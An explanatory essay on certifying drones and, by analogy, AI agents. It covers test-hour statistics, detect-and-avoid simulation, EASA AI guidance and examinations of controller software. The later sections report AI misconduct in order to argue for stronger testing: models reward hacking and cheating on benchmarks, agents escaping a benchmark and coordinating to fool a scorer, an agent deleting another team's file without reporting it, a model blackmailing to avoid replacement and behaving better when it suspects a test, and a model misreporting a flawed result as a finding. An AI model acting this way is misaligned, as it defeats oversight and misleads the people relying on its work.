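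The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for another drone, the 3DR-GS H520-G, came out the same day as the Wingcopter's and are nearly identical. The H520-G weighs five pounds and inspects infrastructure within its pilot's sight, over sparsely populated areas. At full weight and top cruising speed, the Wingcopter has almost fifty times as much kinetic energy. Since the criteria barely differ, most of the extra scrutiny for the Wingcopter must come from the hours and conditions of its tests. The published criteria don't specify how many hours are required.

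### Four ways to fail

The central rule, D&R.300, names four outcomes that fail the test:

- Loss of flight: the drone cannot complete its flight as planned, including the planned landing. Collisions and severe losses of height count, and so does a parachute descent that ends outside the operator's designated recovery zone.
- Loss of control: the drone unintentionally departs from controlled flight, for example in a spin.
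- Loss of containment: the drone leaves its approved area.
- An emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

A flight can count as a failure even if nobody is hurt. Counting harmless failures makes the test more informative, because they are much more common than injuries and a few hundred hours may be enough to reveal them. It also makes the test harder to pass for cautious designs, such as drones that monitor their own condition and land early when something seems wrong. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that such a landing should not invalidate the test if it is in a safe place. The FAA replied that any unplanned landing outside a designated area would invalidate it.

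Several conditions stop applicants from choosing only easy flights. The tests must cover the full range of distances, weights, winds, temperatures and routes, including the most adverse combinations, and the mix of routes must represent the intended work. Flying the drone must not take exceptional skill. The ground equipment may be no better than the minimum the applicant has specified, and technicians may not service the aircraft more often than its instructions prescribe. Once a drone begins compliance testing, every flight it makes must go into the report.

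When a commenter asked what percentage of failures the FAA would accept, the agency answered that "there is no acceptable percentage of failures in testing". It gave no statistical reason, and a longer test could in principle allow a failure or two. The practical case for the strict rule is probably that it makes applicants deal with each failure instead of counting it toward an acceptable rate.

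### Tests in place of analysis

Some public commenters disputed whether test flights are enough. ALPA wanted the FAA to apply the system safety analysis used for crewed aircraft, with its severity grades and probability targets. The FAA considered this inappropriate for such a small and relatively simple aircraft, and said that testing would establish its reliability. EASA suggested requiring applicants either to set system requirements and implement them correctly or to follow a structured development process for critical software. The FAA responded that it meant to evaluate the system as a whole, and that passing the tests would give enough confidence in the components at this level of risk. Two individuals asked for the DO-178C software standard. The FAA said that applicants may use it but don't have to. They must still test all software that could affect safety, track its versions and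 record its defects.

EASA also asked about equipment that a successful flight never uses, such as an emergency recovery system. The FAA said the tests need only show that such equipment does not interfere with normal flight. A drone could therefore pass with a parachute that had never opened. Hours of normal flying provide almost no evidence about whether a fallback works, though other tests deliberately cause some failures, including a lost control link.

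Unlike analysis, the FAA's flight testing doesn't depend on a complete list of failure conditions, so it can expose an interaction between parts that no analyst thought of. But it is unlikely to expose rare problems. A software error triggered by a combination of inputs that occurs once in 10,000 flight hours has about a 3 percent chance of appearing in a 300-hour test, yet it would appear about twice a week in a fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly three hours a day. The methods that ALPA and EASA wanted are aimed at errors like this. The FAA's approach is reasonable where the worst result is usually a small drone coming down in a field, but it becomes harder to justify as the fleet grows or the drones fly over more people.

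### The rule of three

Test hours without a failure can be used to calculate an upper bound on a drone's failure rate. If the drone fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and its failures are independent, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of λ = −ln(0.05)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 hours without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1 failure per 100 hours.

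The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, so the drone's true rate may be far lower. "95 percent" means that a drone with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through the test. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the bound.

| Upper bound on the failure rate, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 100 drones flying day and night |
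|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

One failure in 474 hours, or two in 630, supports the same bound as none in 300. A zero-failure test is the shortest way to establish the bound, but it rejects some good designs. A drone that averages one failure per 1,000 hours, a tenth of the rate the bound allows, still has a 26 percent chance of failing a 300-hour test.

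Repeated attempts are a bigger threat to the result. The Small UAV Coalition asked the FAA not to restart the count automatically after a failure if the applicant finds the cause and proves that a fix works. The FAA left the details to each applicant's means of compliance. Restarting the count without fixing anything would be worse, because an unreliable drone would eventually pass. A drone that fails on average once every 100 hours has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 hours without a failure on its first attempt, but with unlimited restarts it would succeed after about 1,900 hours on average. Applicants must report every flight, so the FAA can see the earlier failures. After a fix, the earlier hours are evidence for the new version only if the fix has not introduced another fault.

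The formula also assumes that the hours are alike. Three hundred hours on one calm route are much weaker evidence than 300 hours across the conditions of real service. Ten drones flying 30 hours each also total 300 hours, but they provide no evidence of how a motor performs after 30 hours, which is one reason the FAA also requires a fatigue test and life limits for parts. The bound is probably cautious because the tests emphasize adverse conditions, in which a drone should fail more often than in ordinary use.

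### What certified drones flew

The FAA cleared the M2, a delivery drone from the Californian company Matternet, to begin durability and reliability testing in May 2020, according to Matternet (2020). The agency issued the type certificate in September 2022, after a four-year evaluation. Matternet (2022) described it as the first in the United States for a non-military uncrewed aircraft and said the process had involved "thousands of flights", but did not state the hours. If there were 3,000 flights of ten minutes each, they would total 500 hours. With no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one per 170 hours.

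Airobotics, an Israeli manufacturer, received what it calls the second such certificate in 2023, for a drone used in emergency response and data collection (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2023). In May 2022, Wingcopter called the publication of its own criteria a critical milestone (Wingcopter, 2022). Matternet, a competitor, describes its M2 as still the only delivery drone with a type certificate (*Regulatory Approvals*). If that is current, Wingcopter has had its criteria for more than four years without obtaining the certificate.

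Amazon reports that its MK30 delivery drone flew 1,070 hours over more than 6,300 flights, although it's unclear whether any of those hours were part of a durability and reliability test. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reports that the campaign ended with 360 hours of FAA certification flights. If all 360 hours were free of failures, they would put an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 120 hours.

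### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The target for catastrophic failures on large aeroplanes is one in a billion hours, a rate far too low to test directly. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the apparent shortcuts don't work either.

One shortcut is to fix errors as they appear, plot how the time between failures grows, and extend the curve. But to confirm that the curve continues to the required rate, testers would have to wait for extremely rare failures. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together would take about as many hours as testing the combined system. Butler and Finelli claimed only that statistical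 testing cannot establish that a given program is very reliable, not that such programs are impossible.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a rational assessor should believe after a test with no failures. Suppose the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 percent chance of surviving 1,000 more, and about a one in a million chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor who is confident about the billion hours after the test must have been nearly as confident before it.

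The best reply is that assessors usually know something beforehand, perhaps from design reviews, mathematical proofs, or experience with similar programs from the same developers. Strigini himself developed this reply with Povyakalo in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). They start from the probability that a program contains no relevant fault and so will never fail in that way. If this probability is 90 percent, and any fault has the least favourable failure rate, then after 1,000 hours without a failure the chance of another 1,000 is at least 97 percent. For an assessor who began with no view, it is 50 percent. The guaranteed chance of another billion hours without a failure is only about 90 percent, so almost all the confidence over that period comes from the earlier evidence.

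Software assurance levels could provide some of that earlier evidence, but regulators have few records of comparable programs from which to calculate a figure such as 90 percent.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) extends the idea to a pair of systems, one complicated and one simple. Testers measure how often the complicated one fails and estimate the probability that the simple one has any fault. If the complicated system fails on one demand in 100, and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple one is faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 10,000. This calculation doesn't require the systems to fail independently, as multiplying two failure rates would, because a simple system without faults works on every demand, including those on which the complicated one fails.

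### From flight hours to tasks

For an AI agent, the natural unit is the task rather than the hour. A payment agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without an error could still fail on 0.3 percent of tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures. To lower this upper bound to one failure a day, the agent would have to complete 3 million test tasks without an error.

Most drone makers could not make three million test flights, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Getting enough trials is therefore easier than in aviation, at least for short tasks. Meeting the assumptions behind the rule of three is harder than getting enough trials.

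The argument from a fault-free program doesn't help with the agent itself, because nobody has good reason to think a large language model has no faults. It could work for a small program that checks the agent's payments. If that program enforces a fixed spending limit and is simple enough to prove correct, Littlewood and Rushby's calculation applies to mistaken payments that exceed the limit. For errors within the limit, such as paying a small false invoice, the regulator would have only the agent's own test record.

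A test also counts only the failures that someone notices. A crashed drone is hard to miss, but a false invoice that an agent has paid looks much like a real one. If the grader catches only half of the failures, a clean record supports a bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain planted shortcuts, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. This detection is dependable for the planted shortcuts, but not for ones the designers did not foresee.

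Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests. It treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. Asking the models is no substitute for monitoring them, because when asked afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

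### Gray Swan's cheating tests

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its safety tests of AI models. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose. The benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

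OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of these models would pass a test that allows no failures.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Repeating a scenario five times adds less evidence than running five different scenarios. A model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could still cheat in about 11 percent of new ones. Running more scenarios would reduce that figure much more than repeating the same 25.

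The scenarios are also not a random sample of any company's work, so an insurer could not reliably estimate a company's failures by multiplying 0.8 percent by its number of invoices. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't enter training data, but this makes the scores harder for outsiders to examine. Drone testers don't need this precaution because an airframe cannot learn a test route. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

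### The same task, again and again

An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are confined to one kind of task. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts might handle nine kinds of task perfectly and always fail at the tenth, or it might have a 10 percent chance of failing at any task. In the first case, a regulator could exclude the tenth kind of task in the operating limits and approve the rest. In the second, excluding any kind of task would not lower the failure rate on the others.

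Repeating each task distinguishes the two agents. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced a measure of the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. With eight attempts, the agent that fails only at one kind of task scores 90 percent, while the one that fails at random scores 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. Agents built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. On the retail tasks, their probability of succeeding on all eight attempts was below 25 percent. Current models are much more capable, so these scores are out of date, but the measure still applies.

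*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy. Several stronger models have come out since, and a regulator would need the same measurements for the exact version under review.

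Agents that work together create another problem, because one agent's failure can cause another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent did if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A thousand clean tasks by isolated agents would therefore be weak evidence of how agents behave when they can read one another's work.

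Isolation can fail during a test. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Because the agents were communicating, counting them as 1,200 independent trials would have been a serious error.

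### Whether the test resembles the work

A drone's concept of operations describes its intended deliveries, so the FAA can ask for test routes that represent them. For an agent with a narrow job, a developer could similarly draw test tasks from past invoices or prescriptions. Tests that developers build from scratch may be unintentionally easier than real work. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks using information they would not have had in the setting the test was meant to imitate. Their success is weak evidence of how they would do without that information.

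An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and transcripts from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

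There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not assign its belief at random, so something else may explain part of the gap. But an assessor who saw only the second group would have reported a rate about eight times too low. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers a theoretical explanation, which is that an agent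 that can tell safety training from ordinary task training can learn to follow safety rules only during safety training.

More test tasks would not correct this. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3 million tasks without a failure only limit how often it could fail in tests it recognises. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel engines ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

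The equivalent test for a payment agent would use a company's real invoices and hold each payment until a person had checked it. The tasks would be genuine, but an agent that detected the checks might still behave differently once they stopped. The checks also have to be thorough enough to catch a plausible false invoice. At one minute each, a person could check 1,000 payments in about 17 hours, but 3 million would take 25 years of full-time work.

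## Simulation, examinations and trained software

Keeping clear of other aircraft is hard to test by flying. Two aircraft rarely come close by chance, and nobody would stage thousands of near misses to measure how often the equipment fails. The duty to keep clear also relied on judgement from the start. US flight rules tell anyone operating an aircraft to stay vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft", and a pilot who has to give way may not pass in front of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it. The rules give no distance for "well clear", so pilots decide for themselves what it means.

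In 1991, J. W. Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, reported that pilots who had no warning of another aircraft spotted it in only 56 percent of test encounters. Detect-and-avoid equipment therefore doesn't have to match perfect eyesight. But engineers can't build it to a standard of "well clear", and regulators can't reject it for falling short, until someone defines the phrase in measurable terms.

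### Turning "well clear" into a measurement

RTCA, a US body that writes technical standards for aircraft electronics, settled on numbers in DO-365, its 2017 standard for detect and avoid on larger drones. Away from airports, a drone is no longer well clear of another aircraft when all of these are true at once:

- Their heights differ by no more than 450 feet.
- On their present courses they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
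- The time left before they come close is 35 seconds or less.

The standard calculates the time as (r² − 4,000²) / (r × v), where r is the horizontal distance in feet and v is the closing speed in feet per second. If two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 300 knots (506 feet per second), the time falls to 35 seconds when they are about 18,600 feet (three nautical miles) apart. Subtracting 4,000² brings the time to zero at 4,000 feet. A drone that slowly overtakes another aircraft therefore breaks the rule if it gets that close, even though a collision might be minutes away.

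These numbers are a compromise. Researchers simulated encounters in which neither aircraft manoeuvred, and looked for a boundary that aircraft could cross with only a small chance of a near collision. The boundary also had to be wide enough to keep drones from repeatedly setting off airliners' collision alarms. An early proposal used a height difference of 700 feet, but the committee reduced it because some aircraft routinely pass each other 500 feet apart. For smaller drones, the standards body ASTM chose 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, with no time element.

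In the basic arrangement under DO-365, a remote pilot still decides how to avoid other aircraft. The equipment detects the other aircraft, raises an alert and displays headings and heights that would keep the drone well clear. The pilot picks one, agrees it with air traffic control if there is time, and sends the command over the control link.

### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

A measurable boundary lets engineers test the system on a computer. They begin with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the main US models from radar recordings. These give the probability of each combination of height, speed, climb and turn, and the probability of each change in them from one second to the next. The computer uses these probabilities to generate two random flight paths, then places them so that the aircraft pass near each other.

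The computer then runs each encounter twice. In the first run, the drone has no detect-and-avoid system and simply follows its path. In the second, the simulation adds the sensors with their measurement errors, the alerts, the delay before the remote pilot responds, and how fast the drone can turn. Engineers repeat this for millions of encounters and count how often the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They call this a near mid-air collision and treat it as the accident to prevent.

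The risk ratio is the number of these collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If a set of encounters produces 100 collisions without the system and 10 with it, the risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the system made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it made flying more dangerous.

The ten remaining collisions may not all come from the original hundred. Perhaps the system failed to prevent eight of them and caused the other two by turning the drone when the aircraft would otherwise have missed each other. Engineers call the second kind induced collisions. Counting them separately doesn't change the ratio, but a regulator should want the separate count because induced collisions often point to a fixable fault in the logic.

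Ten is also too small a count to give a precise estimate. If the count varies only by chance, ten collisions are compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18, and so with a risk ratio of roughly 0.05 to 0.18. With 1,000 remaining collisions, the uncertainty shrinks to about 6 percent either way. The simulations need so many encounters to reach a count that large. Their great advantage over flight tests is that they can produce 1,000 collisions, which flight tests never could.

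The 2020 edition of ASTM's standard for smaller drones, F3442, allows a ratio of at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against aircraft that don't. Separate limits are sensible because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a system has a ratio of 0.02 against aircraft that broadcast and 0.5 against the rest. If nine in ten of the aircraft it might hit are broadcasting, its overall ratio is 0.068, well below both limits. If only half are broadcasting, its overall ratio is 0.26.

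A risk ratio measures how much a system reduces the risk of collision, not how often accidents happen. In busy airspace where a drone without a system would have a near mid-air collision every 10,000 hours, a ratio of 0.1 reduces that to one every 100,000 hours. In a remote area where such encounters happen once in a million hours, a drone without a system would be ten times safer than that. European rules for medium-risk drone operations therefore require lower ratios as traffic gets denser, from 0.66 to 0.33 to 0.1.

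### What the encounter model leaves out

A model built from radar tracks represents only the aircraft that radar detected. Radar coverage is poor near the ground, where most delivery drones fly, and many gliders, balloons and very light aircraft carry no transponder, the device that replies to air traffic radar. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later made separate models of some of these aircraft from satellite-navigation logs. General traffic statistics still poorly describe how crop-spraying aircraft and helicopters landing at accident sites fly, and a national model doesn't show whether an operator's planned route passes a hospital helipad. The recordings also predate large fleets of delivery drones.

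The simulation also simplifies the people involved. In many encounters, the pilot of the other aircraft never reacts, whereas a real pilot might see the drone and turn the same way. The remote pilot is represented by a response time drawn from a distribution. If that distribution comes from volunteers who are watching one aircraft and expecting alerts, it will underestimate how long a pilot takes to respond after hours of supervising a quiet screen. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots' responses in its analysis of the 737 MAX. Engineers check the rest of the simulation with a limited number of staged encounters between real aircraft. These can show that the radar and turning performance match the model, but not that the model contains the right encounters.

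A developer could calculate the same kind of ratio for an agent that pays suppliers. If the agent pays 100 false invoices in a test set without a checking program and 10 with it, the checker's risk ratio is 0.1, and any genuine payments that the checker misdirects are induced errors. But the test set would be harder to justify than an encounter model, because radar records aircraft that passed safely as well as those that came close, while a company knows only about the frauds that somebody discovered. Fraudsters also adapt, so the ratio might be wrong within a few months.

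### Levels of AI and the steps of learning assurance

Engineers can write a rule for when two aircraft are too close, but not for recognising a small aeroplane against a cloudy sky. They train software on examples to do that, so they can no longer trace each requirement to code.

EASA's response begins with the person's role. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels.

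| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not deal with the AI directly |
| 1 | Supplies information or helps with a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Works with the AI and oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations by itself | Intervenes rarely or not at all in real time |

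Level 3 covers very different arrangements. In its June 2026 draft guidance on this level, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human may be "either remotely present, or not present". An aircraft with a remote supervisor who can change its route could therefore share a level with one that nobody can stop. The scale applies only to AI, so an aircraft that follows a programmed route with conventional software has no level, even if its crew can do very little.

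Learning assurance takes the place of that tracing. EASA developed the idea further in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The work runs in roughly this order:

1. The developer defines the task and the conditions in which the software must perform it. For a camera that looks for aircraft, these would include light, weather, distance and the types of aircraft.
2. Staff collect and label data and show that the data cover those conditions in realistic proportions. They keep separate sets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test.
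3. Engineers train the model and record their choices, so that another team could follow what they did.
4. They test the trained model on data it has not met, and check that small changes to the input, such as a little haze, do not change the output unreasonably.
5. They transfer the model to the aircraft's own computer and test it again, because rounding its numbers to fit smaller hardware can alter its behaviour.
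6. Reviewers check the data and the training process independently, and test the finished item against the original requirements.

An inspector can then trace each requirement to data. If the camera must detect gliders at dusk, the developer has to point to images of them in both the training and test sets. This check would catch a developer who had filmed only on sunny mornings. But it works only if somebody thought of gliders at dusk, and it proves nothing about how the software handles images that fall between the examples. The limits on what a clean test can show also apply here, and they are easy to overlook because thousands of images from one flight can be mistaken for thousands of independent tests.

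EASA also considers who or what checks the output. A software tool may need no qualification if someone verifies everything it produces fully and independently. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This test would suit AI agents well. An agent that drafts payments for an accountant who examines each one might need no qualification, but the same agent would need it if it had access to the bank account. A company also couldn't claim the lighter treatment if an employee clicked "approve" on a batch of 500 payments without examining each one.

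### How far the rules have got

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2). The proposal leaves out Level 3, the level that an aircraft without an operator to fall back on would need.

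Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. The announcement reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the second proposal's date.

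The only guidance for Level 3 is the draft of June 2026, the third issue of EASA's concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. The draft came earlier than EASA first planned. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that the agency's first AI plan scheduled Level 3 guidance for 2028. A concept paper is not binding, but the first two issues became useful in practice because EASA applied them to individual certification projects through special conditions. Those projects involved AI that supports pilots, controllers and other users.

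Industry standards usually supply the detailed method for meeting such rules. The one for trained software is ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been writing together since 2019. The first edition is limited to models that are frozen after training, which excludes software that keeps learning in service. Publication has been delayed several times. EASA's September 2026 overview does not mention the standard, which suggests that applicants could not yet rely on it as an accepted method and still had to agree the details with the authority.

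### ACAS Xu, a network with a table behind it

The committee used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, as one of its trial cases. ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to replace the collision alarms in airliners, and RTCA and EUROCAE published its standard in 2020. The aircraft can carry out the system's instructions automatically, which matters when the control link has failed and the remote pilot cannot intervene.

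The standard version uses lookup tables rather than a neural network. Before any flight, a computer works through a grid of possible situations, described by the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and calculates the expected penalty for each possible instruction. The penalties reflect both the risk of collision and the nuisance of unnecessary turns. On board, the software finds the current situation in the tables and picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. Engineers can inspect the tables, but an early version took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers.

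Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues showed in 2016 that small neural networks taking up a few megabytes could imitate the tables. The research version for horizontal turns uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and both speeds, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

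A network that imitates a table will be slightly wrong in places, and a test on a million situations could miss these errors. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, published a program called Reluplex that can search a whole range of inputs for a violation of a stated rule. If it finds none, the rule is proven for every input in the range. Reluplex proved several rules for the ACAS Xu networks, but it also found an input that violated another rule. With plenty of vertical separation and a weak left turn already under way, a network was supposed to either continue that turn or declare the conflict over, and for this input it did neither.

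In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues, a French group that included Airbus engineers, proposed a way to handle such errors. They divided the possible situations into small boxes and tried to prove, for each box, that the network's instruction agreed with the original table. The aircraft may use the network in any box where the proof succeeds. In the remaining boxes, ordinary software uses a stored part of the original table instead. The choice depends only on which box the aircraft is in, not on the network's confidence.

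This is the most favorable case for approving trained software, and its conditions are unusual. The network takes only a few numbers, so the designers can cover every situation with boxes. The table came first, so each situation already has a correct answer. The fallback is also as good as the network, though it takes more memory. Software that detects aircraft in camera images has none of these advantages, because its input is millions of pixels and no table lists the right answer for each image. Even for ACAS Xu, the proof establishes only that the network copies the table. Engineers still have to use simulated encounters and a risk ratio to determine whether the table prevents collisions.

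A payment agent would present the same problem as the camera, because no table lists which of two plausible invoices is false. The remaining option is to give the agent realistic work and have experts judge its performance.

### Air traffic control programs sit the trainee examination

Air traffic control has long used examinations to assess trainees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two computer programs a version of the examination used by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. The researchers came from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers have tools that predict conflicts, but no system in operation makes their decisions for them.

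The examination is part of a five-month basic course built on requirements from the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Trainees work through about 30 practice exercises on a simulator, in a fictional airspace called Medway, and are then examined on exercises they have not seen. The researchers rebuilt both sets in their own simulator. The programs' developers could use the practice exercises as often as they liked but could not see the examination exercises.

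The researchers checked the copy by replaying instructions that real trainees had given and comparing the resulting flight paths with the college's records. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. Instructors had suggested a tolerance of 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically, and at least 92 percent of aircraft in each exercise stayed within it. The researchers inspected the rest by hand to make sure that no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

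Of the two candidates, neither of which was a language model, Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and uses an optimisation algorithm to keep adjusting the plans in search of a safe and efficient combination.

Each program controlled traffic alone in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report that graded four skills: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring airspace. The grades were "not achieved", "partly", "mostly" and "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports together and gave each skill a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate,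 but a pattern of errors may.

| Program and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Seven of the eight grades in the first round were unsatisfactory. Falcon earned the one satisfactory grade because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit heights. Hawk missed exit heights three times in two exercises, once by enough to involve two other sectors, and never had the aircraft circle while it climbed or descended. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans dealt with the immediate conflict but often neglected the wider situation. Falcon's solutions were efficient but did not resemble the orderly, repeatable methods the college teaches.

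Controllers in the basic course must keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon never broke this rule, and the assessor recorded that Hawk had maintained separation throughout. Both were still graded unsatisfactory for safety because the college requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means that aircraft should stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. If one aircraft has to climb towards another's height, the safe technique is to clear it only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. A controller who clears it all the way, intending to turn it later, may also keep the aircraft apart, but only if the radio works and the pilot responds promptly. The comments on Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

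Grading technique is a much better use of 90 minutes than counting losses of separation. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss would support an upper bound of only two per hour, whereas an instructor who grades technique can see a weakness that happened to do no harm that day. The first round of grading also led the developers to change Hawk so that it noticed conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August it was satisfactory in everything except safety, so it still failed. The second round seems to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

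The researchers also tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by programs. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Carvell and colleagues describe this as strong. It is clearly better than chance, and instructors were about as consistent on the programs as on the trainees, but two instructors could easily give a borderline run different grades. This is partly why the written reports and the separate assessor are used.

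### Epoch AI grades models as employees

A language model can sit a similar test for office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks from the October 2026 round in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. Each of six models received about the same background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

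The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The unmet criteria are often the important ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. That conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the experiment had been perfect.

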